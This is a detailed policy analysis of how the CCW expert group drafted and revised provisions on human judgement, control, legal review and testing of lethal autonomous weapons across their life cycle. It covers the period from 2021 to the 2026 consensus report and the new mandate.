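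The order also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and required it to review the directive every year. In late September, around the deadline, the government had not published a new version, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency based on the *Washington Post*. The US has carried out measure C of the declaration through this directive. If the new version drops the senior-level reviews before development and fielding, American practice will change even if the declaration's text does not.

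The United States still favored voluntary rules in November 2026, when it opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and wanted five years to develop non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026).

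## Human judgement and control across the life cycle: the chair's drafts to 2025

States that endorsed the Political Declaration promised to test military AI across its entire life cycle, but made no such promise about human control. In Geneva in July 2024, Robert in den Bosch drafted a separate sentence on control, under which states "must" make sure that autonomous weapons "operate with appropriate control and human judgment" over their "entire life cycle". He kept the idea in later drafts, but by December 2025 it was only a recommendation, and nearly all the concrete control measures concerned a weapon's use.

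### Chairs' papers and expert reports, 2021 to 2023

The group's work for 2020 ended in April 2021 without an agreed report, so its chair, Jānis Kārkliņš, summarised the discussion himself. His summary included possible points of consensus, and Digital Watch lists seven of them. Under one, states "shall" ensure that an operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon, the parameters of its use and the interaction it requires. Another uses the more permissive "can", repeating the group's 2019 agreement that people can exercise responsibility in various ways across the life cycle.

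His phrase "the parameters of the weapon system's use" is closer to Australia's "weapon use parameters" than anything in the guiding principles or the six states' joint papers. This is weak evidence of a link, because "parameters" is an ordinary word among people who plan attacks and the seven points don't list stages.

The next chair circulated papers on 6 and 9 August 2021, according to Reaching Critical Will, but delegations could not agree on conclusions that year either. UNODA lists a Russian working paper on the status of the chair's summary. The clearest call that year for control across the life cycle was still France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021).

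In July 2022 the group spent about two days on substance and the rest of the week on its report. The four paragraphs of conclusions, which the United Nations published that August, do not mention the life cycle. They single out only those who plan and conduct attacks, who must comply with IHL.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the group affirmed in May 2023 that states *must* comply with IHL throughout a weapon's life cycle. It also said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and that operators must have adequate training. "Must" was stronger than the wording of the guiding principles, which had gone no further than "should be considered" and "may".

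This duty requires less of the engineers who design a radar-hunting drone than its wording suggests, because IHL imposes few obligations on weapon design in peacetime beyond legal review. Setting the drone's maximum flight time at two hours instead of thirty minutes, for example, neither complies with IHL nor violates it.

The group also recognised in its 2023 report that control is needed, though it wrote "control" rather than "human control". The Stop Killer Robots coalition complained in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* that the group had not explained what control requires and had ignored widespread demands that systems be predictable, understandable and traceable. It also objected that states could decide for themselves whether a weapon needed any limits on its targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was more positive about the report, seeing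 a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations that could become the basis for new rules. It thought states could take some of the missing detail from their own proposals, parts of which the chair, Flávio Damico of Brazil, had included in his draft.

### Control enters the life-cycle sentence

In den Bosch held three online consultations with the CCW's parties in May and June 2024 before the group discussed his draft of 26 July. The full draft appears in GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary* (2024). Under it, the effects of LAWS must be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", and states have six duties "for this purpose":

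- ensure appropriate control and human judgement across the life cycle
- limit the types of targets
- limit the duration, area and scale of operations
- limit the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from changing its own mission parameters without control and judgement
- train and instruct operators

The list seems to expand the 2023 passage, which has the same order: a duty for the whole life cycle, limits on targets, limits on duration and scope, and training. In den Bosch apparently changed the first item from compliance with IHL to control and judgement. He could have taken the words "entire life cycle" from guiding principle (b), which he reprinted under accountability in the same draft.

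The French and German outline may also have helped. The Netherlands, den Bosch's own country, had joined Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a *Working paper* (2022) on how to structure the group's recommendations. Australia's system of control is a less likely source, because none of its distinctive terms appears in the July draft.

The sentence is awkward because a drone that is still being designed doesn't operate. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) points out that people operate weapons at the use stage of the life cycle, and that control matters most there. At earlier stages, such as design, states have to make sure that such control will be possible. This reading seems the most sensible, because an engineer who fits an abort link is making it possible for someone else to control an attack.

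When the group met in August, delegations argued mainly about whether to put "human" before "control". Many wanted to, while others replied that "control" alone reflected the existing consensus. Delegations also distinguished legal reviews, which parties to Additional Protocol I must conduct, from technical reviews, which each state decides on for itself. Some thought technical reviews should continue throughout the life cycle.

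In den Bosch named four issues that the group still had to resolve in defining LAWS, and one was the point in a weapon's life cycle at which autonomy appears. Suppose an army buys a drone whose operator must confirm each radar before the drone attacks it, and two years later a software update removes that step. The drone then becomes a LAWS long after its design, testing and purchase, and officials at those stages may never have applied the rules for LAWS to it.

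### From November 2024 to December 2025

In den Bosch soon divided the draft into five numbered "boxes". Box I describes what a LAWS is, Box II restates IHL, Box III contains prohibitions and regulations, Box IV further measures, and Box V covers responsibility. By the version of 8 November 2024, the draft gave states separate duties "prior to potential employment and as applicable throughout the entire life cycle", according to Digital Watch. Another version followed on 26 November.

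| Subject | November 2024 | 12 May 2025 | 18 December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the human role | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The same as in May |
| Where the general statement stands | Box II | Box II | Box III |
| Limits on operation | Types of targets, duration, area and scale | The same, with a cap on engagements as an example | Types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, all as parts of "scale" |
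| Changes the weapon makes to itself | None without human control | None to mission parameters without human judgement and control | No *significant* ones to mission parameters without human intervention |

In May 2025 the chair, in den Bosch, presented the phrase in the first row as his new proposal, although he had mostly reversed the order of two nouns. The new order may have suited governments that preferred "judgement". It also means a delegation could read "human" as applying only to "judgement" and not to "control", which was the group's position in 2023.

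The sentence's move from Box II to Box III mattered more. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, the chair explained that Box II covers existing obligations under IHL, while Box III covers obligations specific to LAWS. A state could have cited the sentence as a restatement of the law had it stayed in Box II, but it now looks more like an addition, which a state that thinks existing law is enough can more easily resist.

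In den Bosch also dropped an explicit ban on LAWS that operate without the required control and judgement. His July and November 2024 texts included it, but the December 2025 draft does not. That draft still prohibits using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and "limit" as IHL requires; the July 2024 draft had "control" instead of "limit". Human Rights Watch objected that states now had a duty to ensure judgement and control, but the text did not make clear that a weapon lacking them should be illegal.

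The chair's drafts also gave predictability a smaller role, then dropped it. In July 2024 it was the purpose of control and the other duties. A later version made it one of the measures for ensuring control, requiring the effects of LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use. By December 2025 the clause was gone. Human Rights Watch wanted it restored, arguing that human control cannot be meaningful if the people in charge can't foresee or explain what a weapon does.

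A few delegations had argued in 2024 that these four qualities are not part of IHL and should be removed, which probably explains the deletion. The December draft keeps the test of whether people can anticipate and control a weapon's effects. But it contains nothing similar on traceability, so if the drone hit a weather station, investigators might be unable to work out why its software chose that target.

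In December, the clause on changes a weapon makes to itself covered only "significant" changes, though the chair, in den Bosch, added an express reference to real-time machine learning. Some observers at his January 2026 consultation were uneasy about this limit. They pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted updates to lead to new training and technical support. Many small updates could add up to a large change even if none was significant on its own.

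### What "context-appropriate human judgement and control" means

The rolling text never defines the phrase. In his May 2025 briefing, published by the Government of the Netherlands, in den Bosch asked whether people always need to control LAWS directly or whether indirect control can be enough. He also asked whether taking a device out of its box before use counts as human intervention. "Probably not," he answered, but he didn't know where to draw the line. He was more confident that the necessary level of judgement and control depends on the context, and that everyone agreed on the need for some human involvement or judgement.

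The same month he circulated a background paper on judgement and control and on a weapon's "critical functions" (identifying, selecting and engaging targets). Human Rights Watch (2025) replied on 28 May. By its account, the paper implied that a kill switch is a form of direct control and that parameters set in advance are a form of indirect control, but did not make clear whether there were other forms. The organisation accepted that people don't need absolute control. It argued, however, that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time an operator has to use it, and that the value of pre-set parameters depends on their quality and on how long before the attack they were set.

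A commander who sets the drone's search area of four kilometres by four an hour before launch knows roughly who is inside it. If headquarters had set the same area a month earlier, a field hospital could have moved in since. Human Rights Watch concluded that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because proportionality depends on circumstances that change quickly.

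Human Rights Watch also argued that the available level of human control should determine where a state may use a weapon, and that context should not determine how much control is enough. Governments had once defended cluster munitions as safe to use against tanks in a desert, then used them repeatedly in towns. This is a fair warning about how militaries treat limits on use once they own a weapon. But context also affects how much control is needed, since a drone over open sea needs less supervision than the same drone over a city.

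The December 2025 draft answers in den Bosch's question about indirect control without using the word "indirect". Paragraph III.7 lists five measures through which states "should" ensure judgement and control:

- **A:** keep LAWS under a responsible chain of command, have a human assess the legal obligations, and give due regard to ethics
- **B:** make sure the people responsible for a weapon's use can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting its operation
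- **C:** prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention
- **D:** make sure someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" build in self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation
- **E:** limit the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects"

An army could apply all five to a drone with no radio link. The commander assesses the law and the likely effects before launch, the software keeps the drone inside its perimeter and the approved target library, and the drone destroys itself after thirty minutes. This is possible because the "and/or" in D lets a self-destruct mechanism replace an operator's ability to abort. The draft therefore allows control through limits set in advance. It also does not specify, in A, how close to the attack the human assessment must be.

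E uses the odd phrase "military objects" instead of the usual legal term, "military objectives". Soldiers are not objects, so read literally, E would recommend against using LAWS to attack people. Campaigners evidently did not read it that way, because they kept asking for a ban on anti-personnel systems. According to Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025), the equivalent clause in November 2024 covered objects that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks or missile launchers. That would have excluded, for instance, a civilian building that becomes a lawful target only because soldiers are using it.

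### Where the life cycle appears in the December draft

By 18 December 2025 the draft, which the GGE on LAWS called only a provisional consensus, had several provisions that applied beyond the moment of use:

| Provision | What it covers | Stages | Operative words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| III.6 | Judgement and control to keep the use and effects of LAWS lawful | Use | "is needed" |
| III.7 | The five measures for ensuring judgement and control | Mostly use, with some design features | "should ensure" |
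| III.8 | The prohibitions, requirements and measures | Design, development and use | "must be taken into account" |
| Opening of Box IV | Reviews, testing, training and steps against bias | Before deployment and "throughout the entire life cycle" | "as applicable", "should" |
| IV.3 | Judgement and control | "across the lifecycle" | "should", from the opening |
| V.1 | Responsibility and accountability for decisions about LAWS | "entire life cycle" | "should be considered" |

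III.6 states in general terms why judgement and control matter. It concerns whether a weapon's use and effects are lawful, and it doesn't require judgement and control at every stage. Under III.8, engineers "must" take the measures in Box III into account, so the drone's designers would have to consider a time limit but could reject it. III.8 also names only three stages, leaving out testing, acquisition, training and retirement.

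The provision in the chair's last draft of 2025 that comes closest to life-cycle control in the full sense is IV.3, which says states should "ensure there is context-appropriate human judgement and control" across the life cycle. "Ensure" calls for a result, which "consider" would not. But IV.3 does not specify who exercises judgement at a stage such as study, or over what. The measures in III.7 are mostly about use, and the other measures in Box IV are about preparation, so a ministry could claim to have followed IV.3 by carrying out the rest of the box.

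Under IV.2, states should review modifications that significantly change how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or its expected effects. The six states' 2023 draft articles had left such a duty to an annex, so in den Bosch's draft filled a gap. But its wording is weaker than that of the group's 2018 report, which said that states "must" review significant modifications.

V.1 keeps the life-cycle sentence of guiding principle (b) almost word for word but applies it to more decisions. The principle covers decisions on the *use* of weapons. By May 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had changed this to decisions "with regard to LAWS", which can include an official's decision to buy a drone or an engineer's decision to leave out its radio link. The verb is still "considered", and people remain responsible only as applicable international law provides, which may place little responsibility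 on an engineer.

Campaigners objected most to the opening of Box IV, under which states should take the listed measures "in addition to their legal obligations". Legal review, the first measure listed, is already a legal obligation for parties to Additional Protocol I. Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete the phrase in its statement of 4 March, *Box IV* (2026), because it wanted the whole box to become binding rules. Human Rights Watch made the same request, arguing that steps to prevent harm throughout the life cycle should not carry less weight than the rest of the text.

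In den Bosch may have had the opposite purpose. According to Acheson, he reorganised Box IV because of concerns that it diluted existing obligations. The words "in addition to" can make clear that the recommendations leave the law intact. They do protect the duty in Article 36 of the protocol, but they also make everything else in the box, including IV.3, look optional.

Stop Killer Robots also had a practical objection to IV.4, which recommends testing LAWS through realistic simulations, among other methods. The coalition thought such simulations could indicate how simple, deterministic systems behave, but not more complex ones.

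### One measure through four texts

The limits on targets, duration and area are the easiest part of the life-cycle approach to apply to the drone, because engineers can build them in and a commander can tighten them. In the successive texts, diplomats assigned these limits to different people:

| Text | What states or people do | Design, use or both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint principles, 2022, paragraph 35 | "can" take measures to control or limit targets, duration, area and scale | Both, "across the life-cycle" |
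| Draft articles, 2023, Article 1(2)(c) | "should" consider such measures during development | Design; the commander's adjustments are in Article 5 |
| Expert report, 2023 | "should" limit targets, duration and scope | Both, under the life-cycle duty, with no stage named for the limits |
| Rolling text, December 2025, III.7B | "should" control effects, including by limiting targets, duration, area and engagements | Mainly use; III.8 extends it to design and development |

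The six states had written only that states should consider limits. In its 2023 report, the group wrote that states should set them, though states could still judge whether a limit was necessary. In July 2024 the chair, In den Bosch, went further by writing "must" and adding a cap on the number of engagements. Under such a cap, a commander could allow a drone with several small warheads to make one strike instead of four.

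By December 2025 the chair had returned to "should" and given the limits a purpose, which is to let the people responsible for a weapon's use anticipate and control its effects. This has a practical advantage, because under III.7B the commander has to ask what a limit achieves. A thirty-minute limit, for example, is pointless if the drone can reach a crowded airport in ten. The text still sets no maximum for any of the four limits, and it treats them all as aspects of "scale", a term that doesn't fit the type of target.

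The sources of III.7B are fairly clear. The list of limits comes from the Red Cross position of 2021, by way of the joint principles and the 2023 report. The test of whether people can anticipate and control effects was in the six states' draft articles. When the test appeared in the July 2024 draft, Article 36 credited it to "Australia et al", but Australia comes first alphabetically among the six, so the credit does not show that Australia wrote it.

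Australia could also influence the text through its delegate, who was one of in den Bosch's four "Friends of the Chair". With colleagues from Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland, the delegate helped him consult governments and collect their views, which gave all four countries access to the drafting. But the December text doesn't mention a "system of control", has no sequence of stages like Australia's nine, and uses "parameters" only for targets and missions.

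### What governments wanted

Varella (2025), who follows the talks for Reaching Critical Will, reports in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* that in March 2025 most delegations wanted to keep "context-appropriate human control and judgment" or similar wording, while a minority wanted to delete it. The chair, In den Bosch, pressed delegations to explain their positions rather than just repeat them, and Varella considered the resulting debate one of the group's most in-depth in years.

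The six states behind the joint papers did not all take the same position. The US argued that if a computer can make a battlefield decision that saves lives, using it is more ethical than letting civilians die, and that states should not favour "the dumb weapons of the past". This is a reasonable argument against banning autonomy, but it is less persuasive against requiring control, because a commander can use a precise weapon and still set its limits. The UK had suggested "involvement" instead of "control". According to a United Nations transcript, another delegation shared this preference but could accept the chair's phrase.

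On the last day of the September 2025 session, Brazil read out a statement for 42 states (39 CCW parties and three observers). Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument and noted "growing convergence" around context-appropriate human judgement and control. France, Germany and Pakistan joined the statement. None of the six states did, although Australia had helped the chair with the rolling text.

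In November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted a written version, *Working paper* (2025), on behalf of 42 *parties* and two observers. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa no longer appeared. Both versions predate the December draft, so these states had endorsed the text before in den Bosch changed it. Most observers at his January 2026 consultation still considered it a good basis for negotiations.

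*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reported that more than 70 states supported negotiations on the rolling text by the end of the group's March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined. That figure probably includes observers, since Stop Killer Robots counted only 66 parties in August.

The same week, in den Bosch circulated changes to the first three boxes, and the US proposed replacing judgement and control in Box III with "good faith human judgement and care". Both parts of that phrase have American precedents. The 2022 joint principles refer to judgements "in good faith", and the Political Declaration refers to "appropriate care". Care describes how conscientiously a person acts, while control also depends on whether that person can affect what the weapon does.

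Many delegations rejected the American phrase as too weak to protect civilians. Some governments objected that "human control" is not a term in IHL. Pakistan replied that the group should judge a safeguard by whether it can meet the challenges of this century, not by whether its wording already appears in the law. With one session left before the group had to report, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

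## The consensus report of 2026: which life-cycle duties survived

On 4 September 2026, six months after Belgium's warning, the expert group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. The report says states "must" conduct legal reviews, though according to Türkiye only as far as existing law already obliges each of them to. Other precautions apply at several stages of a weapon's life, but the text lost some of its references to the "life cycle" in the last week of talks. In July the phrase appeared in three provisions, on legal review, testing and responsibility. By 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had apparently removed it from the provision on legal review, and probably from the one on responsibility as well.

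He still used the life-cycle idea when he presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to a United Nations transcript, he described the report's precautions as risk mitigation measures relevant "at various stages of the life cycle". This was his summary, not the report's wording, so it doesn't establish that the phrase is in the adopted text, or which verb goes with it. The UN's transcripts are produced by speech-recognition software and are not official records, so they are a better guide to what delegations wanted than to their exact words.

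### The drafts from June to September

In den Bosch circulated a new rolling text on 5 June and a draft report on 7 July. In early August he suggested changes to the draft's elements, and on 3 September, with a day and a half left, he issued a revision. UNODA lists all four documents. He reminded delegates in September that they had had the text since 5 June, so he had probably carried it over into the July draft with few changes. The paragraph numbers shifted each time, which makes the provisions easier to follow by content:

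| Provision | July draft | August suggestions | 3 September revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully | 34: "shall" | 34: unchanged | Deleted |
| Legal review | 38: "must", "across the life cycle" | 39: adds the four stages of Article 36 | 38: "must", apparently without "life cycle" |
| Testing, training and predictability | 39: "should", across the life cycle | 40: tighter wording on predictability | 39: "should", without "explainable" |
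| Responsibility | 42: extends across the "entire life cycle" | 43: unchanged | 42: apparently one sentence, on decisions about use |
| Taking the elements into account in design, development and use | 37 | 48: "should" | 47: refers to particular paragraphs |

Legal review, a recommendation in the December 2025 text, became a "must" in the July draft. The design clause weakened from "must" in December to "should" by August. The recommendation to ensure human judgement and control across the life cycle, which had come closest to life-cycle control in the full sense, seems to have disappeared. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which goes through the July draft's main provisions, uses the term "life-cycle requirements" only for the paragraphs on legal review and testing.

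The ICRC urged states to keep these requirements because they help make human control meaningful. A commander who limits a radar-hunting drone to thirty minutes still needs testers to find out how it will behave in that time. The ICRC particularly wanted to keep the requirements that weapons be tested in "realistic and variable operational environments" and that they identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way.

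It considered the July elements a strong enough basis to start negotiating a treaty in 2027, but wanted two additions. One was a ban on LAWS that target people. The other was a rule limiting targets to objects that are military "by nature", which the chair had included in earlier drafts but later dropped. To show the risk of allowing other targets, it gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but is back in civilian use when the weapon strikes.

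### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

In August, Robert in den Bosch changed the term for the human role again, to "control and human judgement". The word "human" no longer modified "control". He also replaced "context-appropriate" with a separate paragraph listing the circumstances people should consider.

Delegations debated the change on 1 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel welcomed it because "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, could suggest that someone has to control the weapon continuously. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the paragraph later made clear that humans exercise the control. They could exercise it directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the weapon's anticipated effects that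 its use would be lawful. The December 2025 draft had allowed indirect control only implicitly.

The UK gave the reason most relevant to the life cycle. It argued that the judgement had to stay human, but that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state needs to comply with IHL. It said the life-cycle approach also brings in systems of governance and control, which the group would miss if it concentrated on responsibility at a single point in the life cycle.

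The UK's argument is closer to the thinking behind Australia's system of control than anything in the chair's earlier drafts, because it treats control as something a whole military organisation does. But this is weak evidence that the UK borrowed from Australia, since the UK had traced its approach to its own papers of 2018 and 2020 and didn't credit Australia here. The argument also shows that a government can use the life cycle to ask for less human control at the moment of use. Portugal had insisted that same morning that control must be inherently human.

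Ireland proposed that people should remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant control, which would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Canada could accept control before or during an attack, as long as the text kept the human role in deciding how much control was necessary. The ICRC wanted people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but did not ask for direct control over the weapon.

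Delegations disagreed more sharply about the list of measures for exercising control. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations, or as requirements that must all be met together. The ICRC considered every one of them necessary, even if the details varied, and pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration. It also asked to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which Robert in den Bosch had dropped. Under the August wording, a commander could still limit the drone's targets, flight time and search area, but the text would not specifically prompt them to cap the number of strikes.

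The 3 September revision added "as feasible" to the paragraph on context. Sri Lanka warned that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the measures as a list of options, though it thought the text still recognised that it is people who exercise control.

### Legal review: four stages in place of the life cycle

In August, Robert in den Bosch added "study, development, acquisition or adoption" to the clause on legal review because several states had asked for the exact wording of Article 36. The July draft had listed no stages. According to a United Nations transcript, he said on 2 September that the list was somewhat duplicative, since the clause already referred to the life cycle and all four were stages of it. He restored the list anyway to preserve agreed legal language.

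The four stages in Article 36 end when a military takes a weapon into service, before operators use it, engineers modify it or officials retire it. "Across the life cycle" therefore went further than Article 36, which is why the United States objected to it. The American delegation argued that the protocol names specific stages and that lawyers review *new* weapons. It also rejected the word "must" and suggested using guiding principle (e) of 2019 instead. Sweden pointed out that this principle also contains "must".

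Türkiye, by contrast, objected to the four stages because they came from Additional Protocol I, a treaty it had never joined. The US is not a party either, but it preferred the treaty's stages to life-cycle language.

In the revision of 3 September, the clause on legal review opened with states' obligations under applicable international law, followed by "must". India read this opening aloud that afternoon to propose adding one word, and according to a United Nations transcript, it did not mention the life cycle. Türkiye complained that the clause still listed the four stages and no longer said "as appropriate". Article 36's list of stages had apparently replaced the broader life-cycle phrase it was meant to accompany. The next evening, shortly before adoption, Türkiye still counted legal review among the paragraphs that used "must".

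How far legal review extends beyond purchase depends on a sub-paragraph about modifications. The August version required states to review changes with a "substantial impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. New Zealand considered this circular, since lawyers may need a review to find out whether the impact is substantial. In den Bosch replaced "substantial" with "material" throughout the text, which hardly solves the problem. The UK noticed that, under the draft, lawyers would check whether a modification complied with IHL, when they should check whether the modified weapon could still be used lawfully.

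The US proposed a better test than the chair's, under which states should review a change that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially alter the circumstances in which they may lawfully use it. This would cover an update that made the drone worse at excluding weather radars, since the drone might still be lawful to use over open desert but no longer near an airport. The test's weakness is that "should" recommends a review without requiring one. Brazil suggested the American wording as a compromise, while Russia wanted to delete the sub-paragraph and Chile called it non-negotiable. Delegations were still arguing about it the day before adoption. Without such a clause, a state could claim that a drone with new software is not a new weapon and needs no review.

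### What counts as the weapon

A reviewer also has to know which equipment is part of the LAWS. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report covers any set of weapons and technical components that work together and are *capable* of finding, choosing and attacking a target, with deadly results, without a human operator intervening. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch put on record before the adoption that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function matters.

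This partly settles when autonomy appears in the life cycle, which he had listed as unresolved in 2024. A drone that can attack without confirmation is a LAWS from the start, even if the army's orders require an operator to confirm every radar. It is less clear whether the description covers a drone that would need a software update before it could attack without confirmation.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari identified a further difficulty. Earlier drafts had required a system's components to be functionally integrated. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, so the combination changes with the circumstances and officials cannot always determine it in advance. Sari thought that sensors that only might feed into an attack could require review under Article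 36, and that it was unclear whether states intended this. This is a problem for any life-cycle duty, because each sensor has its own designers, tests and retirement date, and a combination that exists for ten minutes has no life cycle in the ordinary sense.

### Testing, predictability and reliability

The paragraph on testing contained only recommendations. Its general aim was for people to understand what LAWS can and cannot do and what effects to expect. States would pursue this through testing and training, and by ensuring certain qualities in the weapons.

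Testing itself was not very controversial. In den Bosch had narrowed the wording to simulations so that no one would use a battlefield as a testing ground. In August he dropped the word "realistic" because delegations disagreed about what it meant. Ireland wanted the word restored, arguing that purely virtual tests could not give reasonable certainty about changing conditions. The ICRC proposed simulations that represent the expected environment as far as feasible.

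Most of the dispute concerned four qualities: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Pakistan made the fullest case for them. People can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if they can anticipate its behaviour, and that judgement is useful only if the weapon consistently behaves as anticipated. After an attack, investigators cannot hold anyone to account if they cannot trace and explain what happened.

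China wanted to keep only "reliable" and drop "predictable", "traceable" and "explainable". India could also accept "predictable", but it thought nobody knew what "traceable" and "explainable" would mean for engineers. France supported all four terms with a qualifier, since total explainability may be impossible for systems that use machine learning. In den Bosch had removed "adequately" in August, and Türkiye objected that no complex system, human-operated or not, can offer absolute predictability. In the September revision, he restored "adequately" before "reliable", kept "predictable" and "traceable", and dropped "explainable".

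The United States, supported by Israel, still preferred to delete the sub-paragraph. It had also objected to the paragraph's opening, arguing that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It said that the phrase "across the life cycle" made no sense there because testing is already part of the life cycle, and that the term anthropomorphises weapons.

These complaints are surprising because the US launched the Political Declaration, which applies the same phrase to testing. That use makes sense where software changes after purchase. The US position is more consistent on legal status than on vocabulary. The US had used "life cycle" freely in its own non-binding texts, but became wary when the phrase appeared near a "must" in a text that others wanted to turn into a treaty.

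It also wanted the measures tied expressly to compliance with IHL. Ireland and Pakistan were open to that, but Switzerland was more cautious because a recommendation can usefully go further than the law.

When he presented the adopted report, in den Bosch described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. The general aim of the July paragraph therefore survived in some form. He did not mention testing or name any of the four qualities, so it is unclear from his account how much of what the ICRC asked for is in the report.

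### Responsibility, design and manufacture

In the July draft, the paragraph on responsibility ended with a sentence extending responsibility across the entire life cycle, as guiding principle (b) does. Pakistan attached particular importance to that sentence, and the US proposed deleting it as unclear. On 3 September, in den Bosch read out the revised paragraph with a Russian amendment. It was now a single sentence covering decisions "with regard to the use of" LAWS, whereas the previous version had covered decisions with regard to LAWS in general. An engineer's choice to leave out the drone's radio link, which the clause had covered in 2025, apparently fell outside it again.

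The proposed ban on making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully would have applied well before any attack. Norway said the ban complemented legal review, because a state whose lawyers found no lawful use for a weapon must not manufacture it. Russia thought the ban and the review clause contradicted each other, because a proper review would already have stopped production. South Korea and France wanted room for research into countermeasures. Türkiye and India argued that IHL generally governs use, and that bans on production belong in specific treaties like those on chemical weapons or landmines. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September, explaining that some delegations could not accept "shall" and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Germany and others regretted the removal but did not make the paragraph a condition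 for consensus.

Under the design clause, states should take the agreed elements into account when they design, develop and use LAWS. Brazil considered design the most critical phase for making later compliance possible. Israel objected to the clause because some elements matter at only one stage, and asked why anyone should consider legal review during use. One reason to do so is that a drone's software may be updated after it enters service. Mexico wanted to add the study stage. South Korea suggested replacing the clause with the group's more specific 2019 wording on risks in design, development, testing and deployment.

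Türkiye's statement on the evening of adoption places the report's recommendations in paragraph 46, although the elements alone had run to paragraph 47 the day before. If the transcript has the number right, delegates had cut or merged at least two paragraphs since then, including one that came after the clause on legal review. The design clause is a plausible candidate, since Russia, Israel and the US had all asked for its deletion. Austria later complained of important deletions and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had raised at the last minute.

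### The positions of the six states and Türkiye

The six governments behind the joint papers of 2022 and 2023 reacted to the revised draft on the morning of 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript. The table combines those reactions with their comments on particular clauses that week.

| State | View of the revised draft | Position on control or the life cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
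| Australia | Broadly supportive | Wanted only changes needed for consensus, and kept its comments on the human role for informal talks |
| Canada | Could accept it as presented | Preferred "human judgement and control" but could accept the new order |
| Japan | Broadly supportive | Had unspecified preferences, but gave priority to finishing in time |
| South Korea | Ready to accept it | Suggested guiding principle (e) for legal review |
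| United Kingdom | Found it clearer and more concise; still studying it | Supported "control and human judgement", citing the life-cycle approach |
| United States | Liked the structure; had legal concerns | Rejected "across the life cycle" for legal review and testing |

Only the US made an issue of the phrase itself. Australia's short statement mentioned neither the life cycle nor Australia's own system of control. If Australia saw the wording as its contribution, this would have been a natural moment to defend it, but it may have kept quiet to protect a fragile compromise.

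Türkiye made its statement in the last formal meeting before adoption and asked for it to go on the record. It understood "must" to reflect existing obligations and to apply to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. In its reading, references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. It also understood the limit on changes to a weapon's mission parameters to allow autonomous functions that a person has authorised beforehand, including navigation and self-protection.

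No delegation took the floor to disagree when in den Bosch invited further comments. Türkiye's reading doesn't bind the others, but Singapore, Canada and even the ICRC had taken similar views on constant control that week. Türkiye's statement on customary law may matter more, because it joined the consensus without accepting that the clauses with "must" reflect settled custom. That makes it harder for lawyers to cite the report as proof that every state has to conduct legal reviews.

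### The Review Conference and the next mandate

Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters on the second day of the March session, described the planned text as non-binding, and it remained so after the group reached consensus in September. Denmark, France and Portugal stressed in the final week that the elements were not a treaty. The group recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

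At the preparatory meeting, Austria called for a mandate to negotiate, arguing that more deliberation would not resolve the issues the group had left open. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and thought each state should decide what form human control takes. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. The UK hoped to preserve the consensus and build on it.

In November the parties gave the group a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a timetable that runs to 2028. This goes further than the old task of formulating elements, and the period is shorter than the five years the US had wanted for non-binding guidelines. But Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold reported. "Elaborate" allows a treaty, and the UN General Assembly used the same verb in 2019 when it set up a committee to draft a convention on cybercrime. But the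 word does not require a treaty, and any party can still block the result.

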